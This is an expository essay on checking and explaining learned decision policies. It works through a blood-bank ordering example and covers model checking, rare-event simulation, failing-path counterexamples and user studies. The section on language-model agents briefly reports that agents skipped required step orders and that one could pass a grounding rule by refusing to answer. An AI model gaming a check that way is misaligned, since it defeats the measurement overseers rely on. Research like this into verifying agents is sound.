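History explanations also compare actions directly. In the version that Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2024), in *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates*, build on, the user picks a condition d that holds at the end of a recorded run, such as "shortage". The score of an action a in state s is

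Pr(d after k steps, given a) − average of Pr(d after k steps, given a′)

where a′ ranges over the other available actions and the policy makes all later choices. For the small order on a normal Thursday, the score is 5% − 1%, or 4 percentage points. Stock is the same on both sides, so there is no confounding. EDGE works only with the final reward, while these scores work with any condition on the state. In exchange, they require known transition probabilities.

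A very risky alternative can distort the average. Suppose the bank could also order nothing on a normal Thursday, with a 20% risk of shortage. The average risk of the alternatives is then 10.5%, and the small order's score becomes −5.5 points, so it appears to protect the bank even though a large order would still be much safer. With 31 possible order sizes, many of the alternatives will be orders that no manager would consider. Comparing each order with one stated reference avoids this problem.

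Scores over long periods also take a lot of computation in general, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with k. In a chain as small as the platelet policy's, the usual step-by-step recursion would avoid listing them. Saulières and colleagues therefore work backwards in short stretches. They find the most important action in the last few steps, then look for the features of its state that made the outcome likely. Those features become the new condition to explain, and the search moves further back. In their example, Bob is not hungry because he ate, and he could eat because he had gone shopping.

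For a shortage on a Monday, this method might first pick out Friday's order and then look for what left the bank with so little stock that day. That is close to what the manager wants to know. But in the experiments, the intermediate conditions quickly became too narrow. In a Connect Four game that the agent won, the method picked out four moves in 10 seconds, three of which helped set up the winning diagonal. The most important late move had a score of 0.726. By the second intermediate condition, the features fixed the exact position of every piece on the board, and the highest scores for earlier moves fell to 0.003. No single early move made such a specific position much more likely, so the scores gave little reason to prefer one early move to another.

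## What can be checked without an exact model?

An exact answer requires a chain small enough to build, specified transition probabilities, and a policy with no memory of its own. Many real problems lack at least one of these.

Size is a common obstacle, because state counts multiply. The platelet model counts stock in units of four pools, and there are about 325,000 ways to spread at most 30 units over five remaining shelf lives. Counting single pools, up to 120, would give about 235 million. In the bridge model, each extra bridge multiplies the combinations of conditions by ten and of repairs by four, so ten bridges would have 10 billion combinations of conditions and about a million of repairs. Building the chain for a single policy helps little when chance alone can take the system to almost any state.

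A real blood bank also has only records of past demand, not a table of transition probabilities. A recurrent policy, like the one for air compressors, does not assign a single action to each state, so a program cannot look one up.

### Counting runs

The simplest substitute is statistical model checking, which means running the policy many times in a simulator and counting how often something happens. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues point out in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) that the program never has to store the state space, because it generates one run at a time. According to *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025), the method doesn't need the memoryless property, so it also works for recurrent policies. The query can be any pattern a program can recognize in a finished run, such as an under-order followed by a shortage.

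The cost is statistical error. Suppose the policy fails in 2.9% of runs, which is the platelet policy's risk of an "empty" morning within 100 days. Then 1,000 runs contain about 29 failures, and only those 29 provide information about what failing runs have in common. If a share p of m failing runs contains an under-order, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / m )

With p near one half and m = 29, the margin is 18 percentage points either way. The manager would know only that between about a third and two thirds of the failures followed an under-order.

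| Margin for a share near one half | Failing runs needed | Total runs at a 2.9% failure rate | The same runs as years of real operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 points | 29 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 10 points | 96 | 3,300 | 900 |
| 5 points | 384 | 13,000 | 3,600 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 83,000 | 23,000 |

A simulator can easily produce 13,000 runs of 100 days. That is 1.3 million days, or about 3,600 years, which is far longer than any blood bank's records. Logged runs contain real demand, whereas simulated runs repeat any mistake in the simulator. But a log usually has too few failures to answer questions about shares, and it describes the policy the bank was using at the time.

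The formula for the margin is an approximation. Budde and colleagues class it as unsound because, for some true probabilities, the interval misses the right answer more often than it should. If none of 1,000 runs fails, for example, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if failure were impossible. A better method is to find the failure rate p at which n runs would have only a 5% chance of all succeeding. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 1,000 clean runs the rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

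Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly and is valid for every true probability. For a margin of 5 points, it needs about 400 failing runs. Many tools instead use the Okamoto bound, which is also valid but needs ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 738 failing runs. At a 2.9% failure rate, collecting enough failures takes roughly 14,000 runs in total with Clopper–Pearson and 25,000 with Okamoto.

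They also warn against checking the interval after every run and stopping as soon as it looks narrow enough, because this makes wrong answers more frequent. The manager can avoid this by deciding in advance how many failing runs to collect and simulating until the program has that many.

### When failures are rare

The best possible platelet policy has about a 3 in 10 billion chance of reaching "empty" within 100 days, so a simulator would need more than 3 billion runs on average to produce one such failure. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) notes that rarity makes no difference to an exhaustive model checker. A sampling method, however, has to make failures more frequent and then correct its estimate for that change.

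Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulator and then reweights the runs to correct for the change. In the quiet shop, high demand has a probability of 0.03, and there is a shortage on the second day only when demand is high on both of the first two days. The true probability of a shortage that day is therefore 0.03² = 0.0009, or about one run in 1,100. If the simulator raises the probability of high demand to 0.5, a quarter of the runs have a shortage. Each of these runs is given a weight of (0.03/0.5)² = 0.0036, which recovers the true probability, 0.25 × 0.0036 = 0.0009.

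This works well if the analyst knows how failures happen. If platelet shortages sometimes follow a quiet week in which a lot of stock expires, a simulator with inflated demand will hardly ever produce those shortages, so the estimate can look precise even though it omits them. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) identifies the lack of a formal error bound as the method's main limitation. Good sampling probabilities are even harder to choose for long runs with many possible states. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) proposes an algorithm that adapts these probabilities to the state as sampling proceeds.

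Importance splitting copies promising runs without changing the probabilities. In the quiet shop, about 3% of runs begin the second day with 1 unit. The program makes many copies of these runs and continues each copy with newly sampled demand. About 3% of the copies run short that day, and multiplying the two fractions gives 0.0009 again.

The program needs a score for how close a state is to failure so that it can decide which runs to copy. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) describes finding a good score as a well-known difficulty, and *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) adds that efficiency depends strongly on the thresholds at which runs split. For platelets, total stock is an obvious but poor score because six units that expire tonight count the same as six fresh ones.

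Splitting has another drawback for questions about earlier orders, because copies share everything that happened before the split. If 1,000 failing runs descend from ten originals, they contain only ten independent histories up to that point. The estimated failure rate may still be accurate, but the estimated share of failures that followed an early under-order would be about as uncertain as if the manager had seen only ten failures.

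### Bounds instead of single probabilities

Simulation and exact checking both depend on the transition probabilities, and a small error in these can produce a larger error in the result. The busy shop's five-day risk of 27.3% assumes that the probability of high demand is exactly 0.3. The same recursion gives 20.0% if the true value is 0.25 and 35.2% if it is 0.35. The shop would need about 320 days of records to estimate the daily probability to within 5 percentage points, and its estimated five-day risk could still be off by 7 or 8 points.

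Such errors have a rough upper limit. Suppose the model's probability for any set of outcomes on a given day is wrong by at most ε. One can then run the model and the real system side by side so that the probability that they first differ on any given day is at most ε. The model's probability for any event over n days is therefore wrong by at most n × ε. For the shop, this limit is 5 × 0.05, or 25 percentage points, about three times the actual error. For a 100-day platelet query, a daily error of 0.1 percentage points gives a limit of 10 points, which is too loose to be useful when the answer is 2.9%.

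An interval model gives much tighter limits. Each transition gets a range instead of a number, and the model checker computes the highest and lowest probabilities that the ranges allow. For the highest, the recursion becomes

pₙ(s) = max Σ P(s, s′) · pₙ₋₁(s′)

where the maximum is over all probabilities within the ranges that add up to 1. With a range of 0.25 to 0.35 for high demand, the shop's risk lies between 20.0% and 35.2%. These limits hold even if the probability changes from day to day, provided it stays within the range. They fail if one busy day makes the next much busier and pushes the probability to 0.5.

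The limits can also be wider than necessary. Suppose a query counts both shortages and expired units. To find the worst case, the model checker may make high demand more likely when stock is low and low demand more likely when stock is high. But if demand doesn't depend on stock, the same probabilities must apply at every stock level, so this worst case is impossible. The problem is worse for shares than for probabilities. If the probability of an under-order followed by a shortage is between 0.03 and 0.05, and the probability of any shortage is between 0.05 and 0.07, dividing the limits puts the share anywhere from 43% to 100%. Optimizing the share itself may narrow this range.

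Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use intervals of probabilities for systems with too many states to list, including continuous ones. Their method groups states into regions. Within one region, a network might give an action a probability of 0.6 in some states and 0.8 in others, so the abstract model gives that action a range that covers every probability in the region. They find these ranges with abstract interpretation, which calculates what a network can output for a whole set of inputs, and mixed-integer linear programming, which turns the network into an optimization problem. Where the ranges are too wide to be useful, they split regions into smaller ones.

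This approach guarantees an upper limit on the probability of failure, provided the description of the environment is correct. If the limit is 4%, the true probability is no higher. Sampling, by contrast, can never completely rule out a failure that no run reached. However, the limit may be far above the true risk, and Gross and Spieker note that this approach scales poorly to networks with many layers and neurons.

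### Searching for runs that fail

Sometimes a manager just wants an example of a run that goes wrong. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, calls the search for such an example falsification and distinguishes it from finding the most likely failure or estimating the probability of failure.

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines falsification with model checking. The method groups similar states from recorded runs into clusters, then builds a graph with transition probabilities estimated from the data. A cluster counts as unsafe if a learned estimate of its future safety costs is above a threshold. The model checker Storm then checks whether the policy is likely enough to reach its goal without entering an unsafe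 cluster.

If Storm finds no violation, a second stage looks for failures that may be missing from the graph. It runs the policy from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk. When a state closely resembles the recorded data, the program alters it to steer the search toward less familiar states. It records a violation whenever the estimated risk crosses a threshold.

The researchers ran both stages on two navigation tasks and a simulation of insulin dosing, limiting the search to 100 episodes. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. The search found 94 in the Maze navigation task and 86 in Navigation2, more than either of two rival search methods. In insulin dosing, the rival method DRLFuzz found the most, 100, but its violations were much closer to the recorded data.

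Another test shows that finding no violations in a learned graph is weak evidence of safety. After the researchers added a safeguard that replaces risky actions, Storm found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 and 57. The results also depended on how states were grouped, and with a standard clustering method Storm found just two violations, both in Navigation2. Even with the better method, the cluster's action matched the policy's own in only 37% of clusters for insulin dosing, compared with 83% for Navigation2.

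These counts are not failure rates, because the search chooses its own starting points and alters states along the way, so it may reach situations the policy would never meet in normal use. A "violation" is also only a high risk estimate, which need not lead to a collision or dangerously low blood sugar. Storm's findings need checking too, although Le and colleagues treat them as certain. If one recorded run enters a cluster safely and another leaves the same cluster for an unsafe one, the graph contains a path that neither run took.

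Le and colleagues also prove that their method misses a violation with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a cluster marked as high-risk, that the risk estimates are accurate everywhere, and that the program reliably recognizes unfamiliar states. The first assumption is hard to accept for a graph built from limited data, since gaps in that data are why a search is needed.

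The choice of starting points is especially difficult for the question about under-orders. In the busy shop, the riskiest state is a morning with 1 unit, but it would have taken a larger order the morning before to prevent the shortage. A search that starts with 1 unit will find many shortages but none of the orders that led to them. The manager should start the search several days earlier, or trace each failing state back to a run that actually reached it.

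### Ranking runs for inspection

A collection of runs may be too large for anyone to read. F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank whole runs so that a person can look at a few. Their score for a run is the average over its steps of

( max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) ) × R(s, a)

The first factor is the gap in value between the best and worst actions in the state, which is large when the choice matters. The second factor is a weight. The version that worked best measures how close the state's value is to the value at the end of the run.

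They tested it on runs recorded throughout training, so the runs included both good and bad behavior. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five runs with the highest scores had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The five that ranked highest on the gap alone averaged 117, and all reached the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, the difference was small, with 68.8 steps against 70.0.

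The researchers then took the best run and, at each step, forced a different action before letting the policy continue. In Acrobot, every alternative took longer than the original. When they did the same with the run that ranked best by the gap alone, some alternatives were shorter.

This test shows that the score picks out successful runs, partly because the weight rises with expected reward by design. It provides little information about failures. A run that ends in shortage would tend to score low for the same reason, and a manager can find such runs by filtering for shortages. The comparison with forced alternatives is also less reliable when chance plays a large part. The best of many platelet runs probably had lucky demand, so a new run from any point along it will tend to do worse, even if the forced order was just as good as the original.

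F and colleagues report that ranking becomes less useful for a fully trained agent because most of its runs are nearly equal in quality. They suggest looking for the few critical states within a run instead, which would be more useful for a blood bank with a trained policy.

### A small model for a policy trained elsewhere

In the bridge study, Gross proposes another way to handle a large or continuous environment, which is to write a small discrete model that keeps the environment's essential structure and run the existing policy in it. He claims that such a model is enough to debug the policy, whatever the scale at which it was trained. The guarantees apply only to the small model, but he argues that faults such as a bias towards one bridge belong to the policy itself and may carry over to similar environments.

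The study doesn't test this claim, because the bridge policy was trained in the same model that Gross used to analyze it.

Part of the argument is sound, because a network gives the same output for the same input wherever that input comes from. If it orders nothing when it receives "Friday, two units in stock", it will also order nothing for that input in the real bank. But the environment affects whether the bank ever has two units on a Friday and what happens next. The same ordering rule was far riskier in the busy shop than in the quiet one, so a pattern in trajectories may be common in the small model and almost absent in the large one.

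The inputs may not match either. A small model usually leaves out some of the network's training inputs, such as the blood groups in stock, and the engineer has to fill them in. Using a constant value may create combinations that were absent from training, and the network's strange response would then look like a fault in the policy. Rounding has a similar effect. A network trained on single pools might order 14, but a model in units of four must round that to 12 or 16.

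A small model can also hide faults. If it treats each day's demand as independent, the policy will rarely encounter the long busy spells in which it might do badly. A fault found in the small model is a hypothesis about the large environment, which the engineer can test by recreating the situation in the original simulator and sampling runs from there. If the small model shows no faults, the engineer has no situation to recreate and has learned little about the situations the model leaves out.

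### Recorded runs of language-model agents

For an agent built on a language model, nobody can list the states at all, since the agent's next step may depend on everything in its context. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, apply temporal logic to the record of what the agent did. Each recorded tool call takes the place of a state. It consists of the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the run. A rule such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation" becomes

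G (search → F cite)

and a program can check it on a finished run without asking another language model to judge. A run's compliance score is the weighted share of its rules that it satisfies.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of task, with 360 runs per model. The tasks used simple arithmetic tools and had known correct procedures. Every model did worst on rules about the overall order of tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of these checks. Qwen3-Next-80B had a compliance score of 0.87 but was right only 43% of the time. Checking only the final answers would have missed both patterns.

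How much harm a wrong order does depends on the tools. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of the violations to shortcuts, such as making calls in parallel that should have been sequential. This may be harmless with arithmetic tools, but an agent that sends a payment before checking the account could do a lot of harm. An agent can also satisfy a rule without doing the task. In a separate test, every name in an answer had to appear in some tool's output, and an agent could pass by refusing to answer.

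The verdict on each recorded run is exact, but it covers only that run. Estimating how often the agent will break a rule in future requires the same sample sizes as in the platelet case, and new runs must resemble the recorded ones. If about half of 360 independent runs break the rule, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent, so the real margin is probably larger.

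Queries about probabilities from any point in a run again require states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) groups similar steps into clusters, counts the transitions between them and fits a Markov chain. It also tests whether the next cluster depends on more than the current one, in which case a simple chain would be misleading. On seven controlled sets of runs, the chain's predictions of success within a given number of steps were within 5.3 points of the results in held-out data. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead builds its states from true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. With either method, later queries can't recover differences the states leave out, as with the "empty" label.

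## Where do the questions come from, and do the answers help people?

Every query about the blood bank started from a suspicion. Learned ordering policies are known to order too little on certain days, so the manager asked about under-orders. Suppose that, by an accident of training, the network also places a huge order whenever exactly seven fresh units are on the shelf, and a tenth of the stock expires as a result. Queries about shortages would not reveal this, even if their answers were exact.

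A manager can probably list the outcomes to avoid, such as patients going without and units expiring, but foreseeing how a network will cause them is much harder.

### Questions from experts and users

One reply to this objection is that people who know the field can list its hazards. For a blood bank, the list might include shortages on two consecutive days or almost no stock on a Friday night. Experts can also fill in the details of common forms of requirement, which Amitai and colleagues describe as standard practice in verification. But *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* warns that writing specifications by hand is slow and error-prone, and requires a detailed understanding of the system. Even a reasonable description can easily go wrong, as the label "empty" does by missing many shortages.

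Experts may also prefer the questions their methods can answer. For *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues consulted three reinforcement learning researchers before building an interface for questioning a policy. Users can ask why the policy takes an action, why it doesn't take another, and when it takes an action. "When" here means "in which states", so none of the questions is about the order of events.

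Amitai and colleagues instead asked people in pilot studies what they would like to see an agent do. Some answers involved time, such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log." But a program can't search for that unless someone specifies how long "takes time" is. The researchers settled on drop-down menus for the start of a clip, its end, and one condition in between. The menus for the highway simulation allow 30,000 queries, yet users wanted to ask about speed and the distance to other cars, which the menus left out.

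### Formulas learned from good and bad policies

A program can also look for the question itself. The tool in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, called PriTL, takes a list of labels and a set of Markov chains that someone has sorted into good and bad. It works in three steps:

1. It writes out temporal formulas in order of size, skipping those that are equivalent to simpler ones.
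2. PRISM computes the probability of each formula in every chain. If the lowest probability among the good chains is more than 0.05 above the highest among the bad ones, the tool puts a threshold halfway between them and reports the formula.
3. If no single formula separates the groups, the tool tries joining several with "and" or "or".

One test used a slippery grid with holes in the ice. Ten good policies had learned to reach a campsite without falling into a hole, and ten bad ones had learned only to reach the campsite. After checking 24 formulas in under two seconds, PriTL returned

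P>0.76[G ¬hole]

Every good policy has a probability above 76% of never falling into a hole, and every bad policy has a lower one. "Hole" was one of the tool's three labels, but the researchers did not tell it that holes were the problem. At least one bad policy avoids the holes more than half the time, because 76% is halfway between its probability and that of a good policy, which cannot exceed 100%.

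The tool stops at the shortest formula that works, which may leave out the order of events. In another test, PriTL compared well-trained and poorly trained policies on the task of visiting campsite a and then campsite b. With ten chains it returned P>0.97[F b]. With more chains it returned P>0.94[F a] ∧ P>0.97[F b]. Both formulas separate the groups, but neither requires a to come before b.

The blood bank manager could give PriTL the chain of good weeks and the chain of bad weeks. In the Thursday model, 81% of good weeks contain an under-order, compared with 67% of bad ones. With "under-order" as its only label, PriTL could therefore return P>0.74[F under] as the formula that distinguishes good weeks from bad ones. The formula is correct, but a manager who took it as advice would order less and cause more shortages.

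### Patterns in failing paths

A manager who already knows which outcome is bad can also read the paths that lead to it. A single bad run is enough to disprove "the shop never runs short", but not "the five-day risk is at most 20%". A counterexample to a limit on probability is a set of bad paths whose total probability exceeds that limit (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014, *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*).

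Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, showed that finding the smallest such set is a shortest-path problem. A path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so if each transition's length is the negative logarithm of its probability, the most probable failing path is the shortest. A route-finding algorithm can then list failing paths from the most probable downwards until their total probability passes the limit.

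For the busy shop with two stock levels, four paths are enough to disprove the 20% rule:

| Demand, day by day | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Low, high, high | 0.063 | 0.153 |
| Low, low, high, high | 0.044 | 0.197 |
| Low, low, low, high, high | 0.031 | 0.228 |

All four end with the shop having 3 units, ordering 1, and then having high demand two days in a row. Someone who had never thought about the order at stock 3 might notice it here. But the shop orders 1 unit on the first morning of every run, including the runs that go well, so the list alone doesn't show that the small order is to blame.

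*Representing PCTL Counterexamples* (Damman, 2008) found that the number of paths in such lists may grow exponentially in practice. Suppose no outcome of a day's demand has a probability above 25%. A path that fails on day 20 then has a probability of at most about one in a trillion, and it would take more than ten billion such paths to account for one percentage point of risk. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) therefore groups paths likely to give the user similar information. In the shop, one sensible group would contain every path that ends with the small order and two busy days.

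In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use failing paths to explain a shield, a program that blocks risky actions. When a user asks why the shield blocked an action, their method assumes that the agent takes that action once and the safest available action from then on. It collects the most probable failing paths until their total probability reaches the permitted risk, then merges those that begin the same way into a tree. In one icy grid, the tree for moving north from a certain square contains paths with a total probability of 0.08, so the move exceeds the limit of 0.075 even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the size of the trees and leave a user study to future work.

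Failing paths can reveal an unexpected route to a known failure, but someone has to specify the failure first. An automated search for failing runs also needs a definition of a violation.

### Asking whether a different order was possible

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, let users start from what they expected to happen. In their main example, three robots fight a fire, remove an obstacle and rescue a victim. The user sees one plan that the robots follow, and might ask why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle before robot II fights the fire alone. The program writes this in PCTL* as

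P>0[F (obstacle_I_II ∧ F fire_II)]

The threshold of zero means the query tests only whether the order is possible. PRISM checks the formula on a small model built from sampled runs, whose states record which robots have completed which tasks. If no path satisfies the formula, the program samples up to ten more runs, beginning with the states that match the most steps of the query, and checks again.

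If there is still no match, the program looks for the first step that fails. It compares the states in which robots complete the task in that step with all other states and finds a short logical description of the difference. In the sampled runs, robots removed the obstacle only after robots II and III had fought the fire, so the explanation is that the robots must fight the fire first. The program then corrects that step of the query and repeats the process until it has explained every failure. In tests with up to nine agents, this took between about one second and two minutes.

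The word "must" may be too strong, because the explanation would be the same if the robots could remove the obstacle first but had learned to start with the fire. A "yes" is also less certain than the paper's proof suggests. The proof relies on each transition in the path having occurred in some sampled run, but the transitions may come from different runs, and perhaps no single run can follow the whole path.

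Boggess and colleagues tested the explanations on 88 people. Each participant saw explanations from the new method and from an adapted older one, in random order, and used them to judge whether further plans were feasible. On average, they answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 with the old ones. They also rated the new explanations significantly higher for understanding, satisfaction, detail and helpfulness in answering the questions. Ratings did not differ significantly for completeness, or for helping people judge how reliable and trustworthy the robots were.

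The gap in correct answers is very large, but the older method explained only the first failure and could miss the need for robots to cooperate. In the paper's printed example, participants could not have answered correctly without the missing reason. The study therefore shows mainly that people can use a complete explanation. The researchers wrote the queries in advance, so the study doesn't show whether users would ask useful ones.

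A manager would also need a different form of query. An under-order followed by a shortage is possible under almost any policy, so the query P>0 would nearly always return "yes".

### The status of a rule at each moment

A manager reading the log of a single 100-day run may also want to know where it went wrong. *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime* (Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2024) assigns each temporal rule a status at every step. If the run breaks the rule, the status is "violated". Otherwise the rule is "active" while its condition applies and later events can still affect whether it holds, "satisfied" at the last active step, and "inactive" the rest of the time.

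They first tried this on an agent learning to collect a key, open a door and reach a treasure chest. One rule was that an agent with the key must eventually open the door:

G (key → F open_door)

Early in training, the agent reached the key in 21 of 25 runs but opened the door in only one of them. Twenty rounds of training later, it completed both steps in 11 of 25 runs. Average reward also rose, but it doesn't show which step the agent was failing at.

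They also applied the method to a 3,400-step run of an agent playing Minecraft. At step 600, the statuses showed that the agent had obtained a wooden pickaxe at step 592, and that it had a stick but no cobblestone to make a stone pickaxe.

In the blood bank, the rule might be that an adequate order must follow every under-order within two days. The manager could then see when an under-order triggered the rule and when a later order satisfied it. But the status at each step depends on the whole run, so if the bank breaks the rule in week ten, the rule counts as violated from the first day. The method therefore works only on finished runs. Brindise and colleagues write that how useful the method is to users in practice needs further study.

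### What user studies have measured

Huber, Weitz and André (2021) compared state-level and trajectory-level aids. They trained three agents to play Pacman with different rewards, so that one pursued only power pills, for example, and another avoided ghosts especially strongly. They divided 133 people into four groups. Two groups watched clips around five randomly chosen moments, and the other two watched clips around five moments when the choice of action mattered most, measured by the gap in Q-value between the best and second-best actions. Each clip included ten steps before and after the chosen moment. One group in each pair saw clips with saliency maps. No group saw saliency maps without clips, because someone always has to choose which states to show.

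Huber, Weitz and colleagues report in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* that people who saw the important moments were more satisfied and better at identifying the objects that mattered to each agent. Among participants who weren't shown saliency maps, those who saw the important moments were also better at choosing the stronger of two agents. The maps made no significant difference, although there was some sign that they helped people describe strategies in words. Most participants didn't mention using them. Moving maps are hard to follow in a video, and one participant wasn't sure whether it was good for an agent to look around the board.

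So which parts of a run people saw mattered more than whether the clips marked the agent's inputs. But these clips were only 21 steps long and didn't show how often anything happened.

Later studies tried other aids. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaced the saliency maps with a breakdown of expected reward by source. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), people preferred summaries written by a language model to selected clips, and identified agents at least as well with the summaries. In a 20-person study, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* found that summaries of how a team coordinates helped people answer questions about the team, though people showed only a limited preference for the summaries. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes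 a randomized trial, with 70 people, of how well people recognize the causes of an agent's failures.

Amitai and colleagues came closest to testing a search for a fault. They first checked whether 40 people without special training could understand the query menus. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly. Nearly all the errors came from confusing the positions of cars or misunderstanding the condition on what happens between the start and end of a clip. Many of those who struggled with this condition ignored it, though it is the part of the query that covers the course of events.

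The second study used a simulated car that drove normally until it was in the second lane with another car just below it on the screen. It then began trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of the fault, suggested what triggered it, and tested their ideas. Eight could search for clips with queries, and the other five could watch 40 clips that an algorithm had selected as important. Four of the eight found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five.

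The groups are too small to compare statistically, but the students' reasoning is informative. Four of the five who watched selected clips had the right trigger among their first ideas, compared with two of the eight who used queries. Three of those five then gave it up for a vaguer answer. One said that even 100 more videos of the behavior wouldn't help "because I need to refute." The students with queries could look for evidence against their ideas, for example by asking for clips with another car just below but in a different lane.

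| Study | Aid | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Clips, with or without saliency maps | Describe strategies and choose the better agent |
| Boggess and colleagues | Reasons why a plan fails | Judge whether another plan is feasible |
| *From Actions to Words* | Written summaries | Identify an agent |
| *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* | Explanations of single actions | Find what in the agent's surroundings led to an unexpected action |
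| Amitai and colleagues | Clips that match a query | Find the situation that triggers dangerous driving |

No published study seems to have tested whether people can find a failure like under-ordering. The driving fault's trigger was visible in a single frame, and the researchers told the students what the bad behavior was. An order of six units doesn't look wrong in a clip, so people would have to compare many runs to find a tendency to under-order before shortages. The query tool showed them at most four matching clips at a time.

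### What should come with the number

Suppose the manager's software reports that 67% of shortages follow an under-order. The manager could easily take this to mean that 67% of under-orders lead to a shortage, but in the Thursday model only 5% do. Counts make the difference easier to see. Out of 1,000 Thursdays, 800 have an under-order, and 40 of those lead to a shortage. The software should also give the percentage of weeks without a shortage that had an under-order.

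Each figure should come with the number of runs it is based on. In one test by Brindise and colleagues, the agent reached the treasure earlier, on average, than it opened the door, although the treasure was behind the door. Only two of the 100 runs reached the treasure, both fairly early, while the average for the door included many slower runs. Someone who saw only the averages might have concluded that the agent had found a way around the door.

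The report should also define its labels in terms the manager can check. For "under-order", it could name the reference order and give its size on a typical Friday. If "shortage" means an empty shelf in the morning, it should state that too.

An example run shows the manager what the labels refer to. The software should draw it at random from the runs that end in a shortage, according to their probabilities, because the most dramatic run may be very unusual. The example should also start early enough to show what caused the shortage. In the driving study, students complained that the selected clips often showed the moments before a crash but not what had caused it. Platelets keep for five days, so the example should probably begin at least five days before the shortage.

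A second example should show an under-order that did no harm. Two runs are too few to estimate frequencies, but they may reveal a bad definition of an under-order. If the software marks an order as too small but an experienced manager would have placed the same order, the reference order may need correcting before anyone relies on the 67%.
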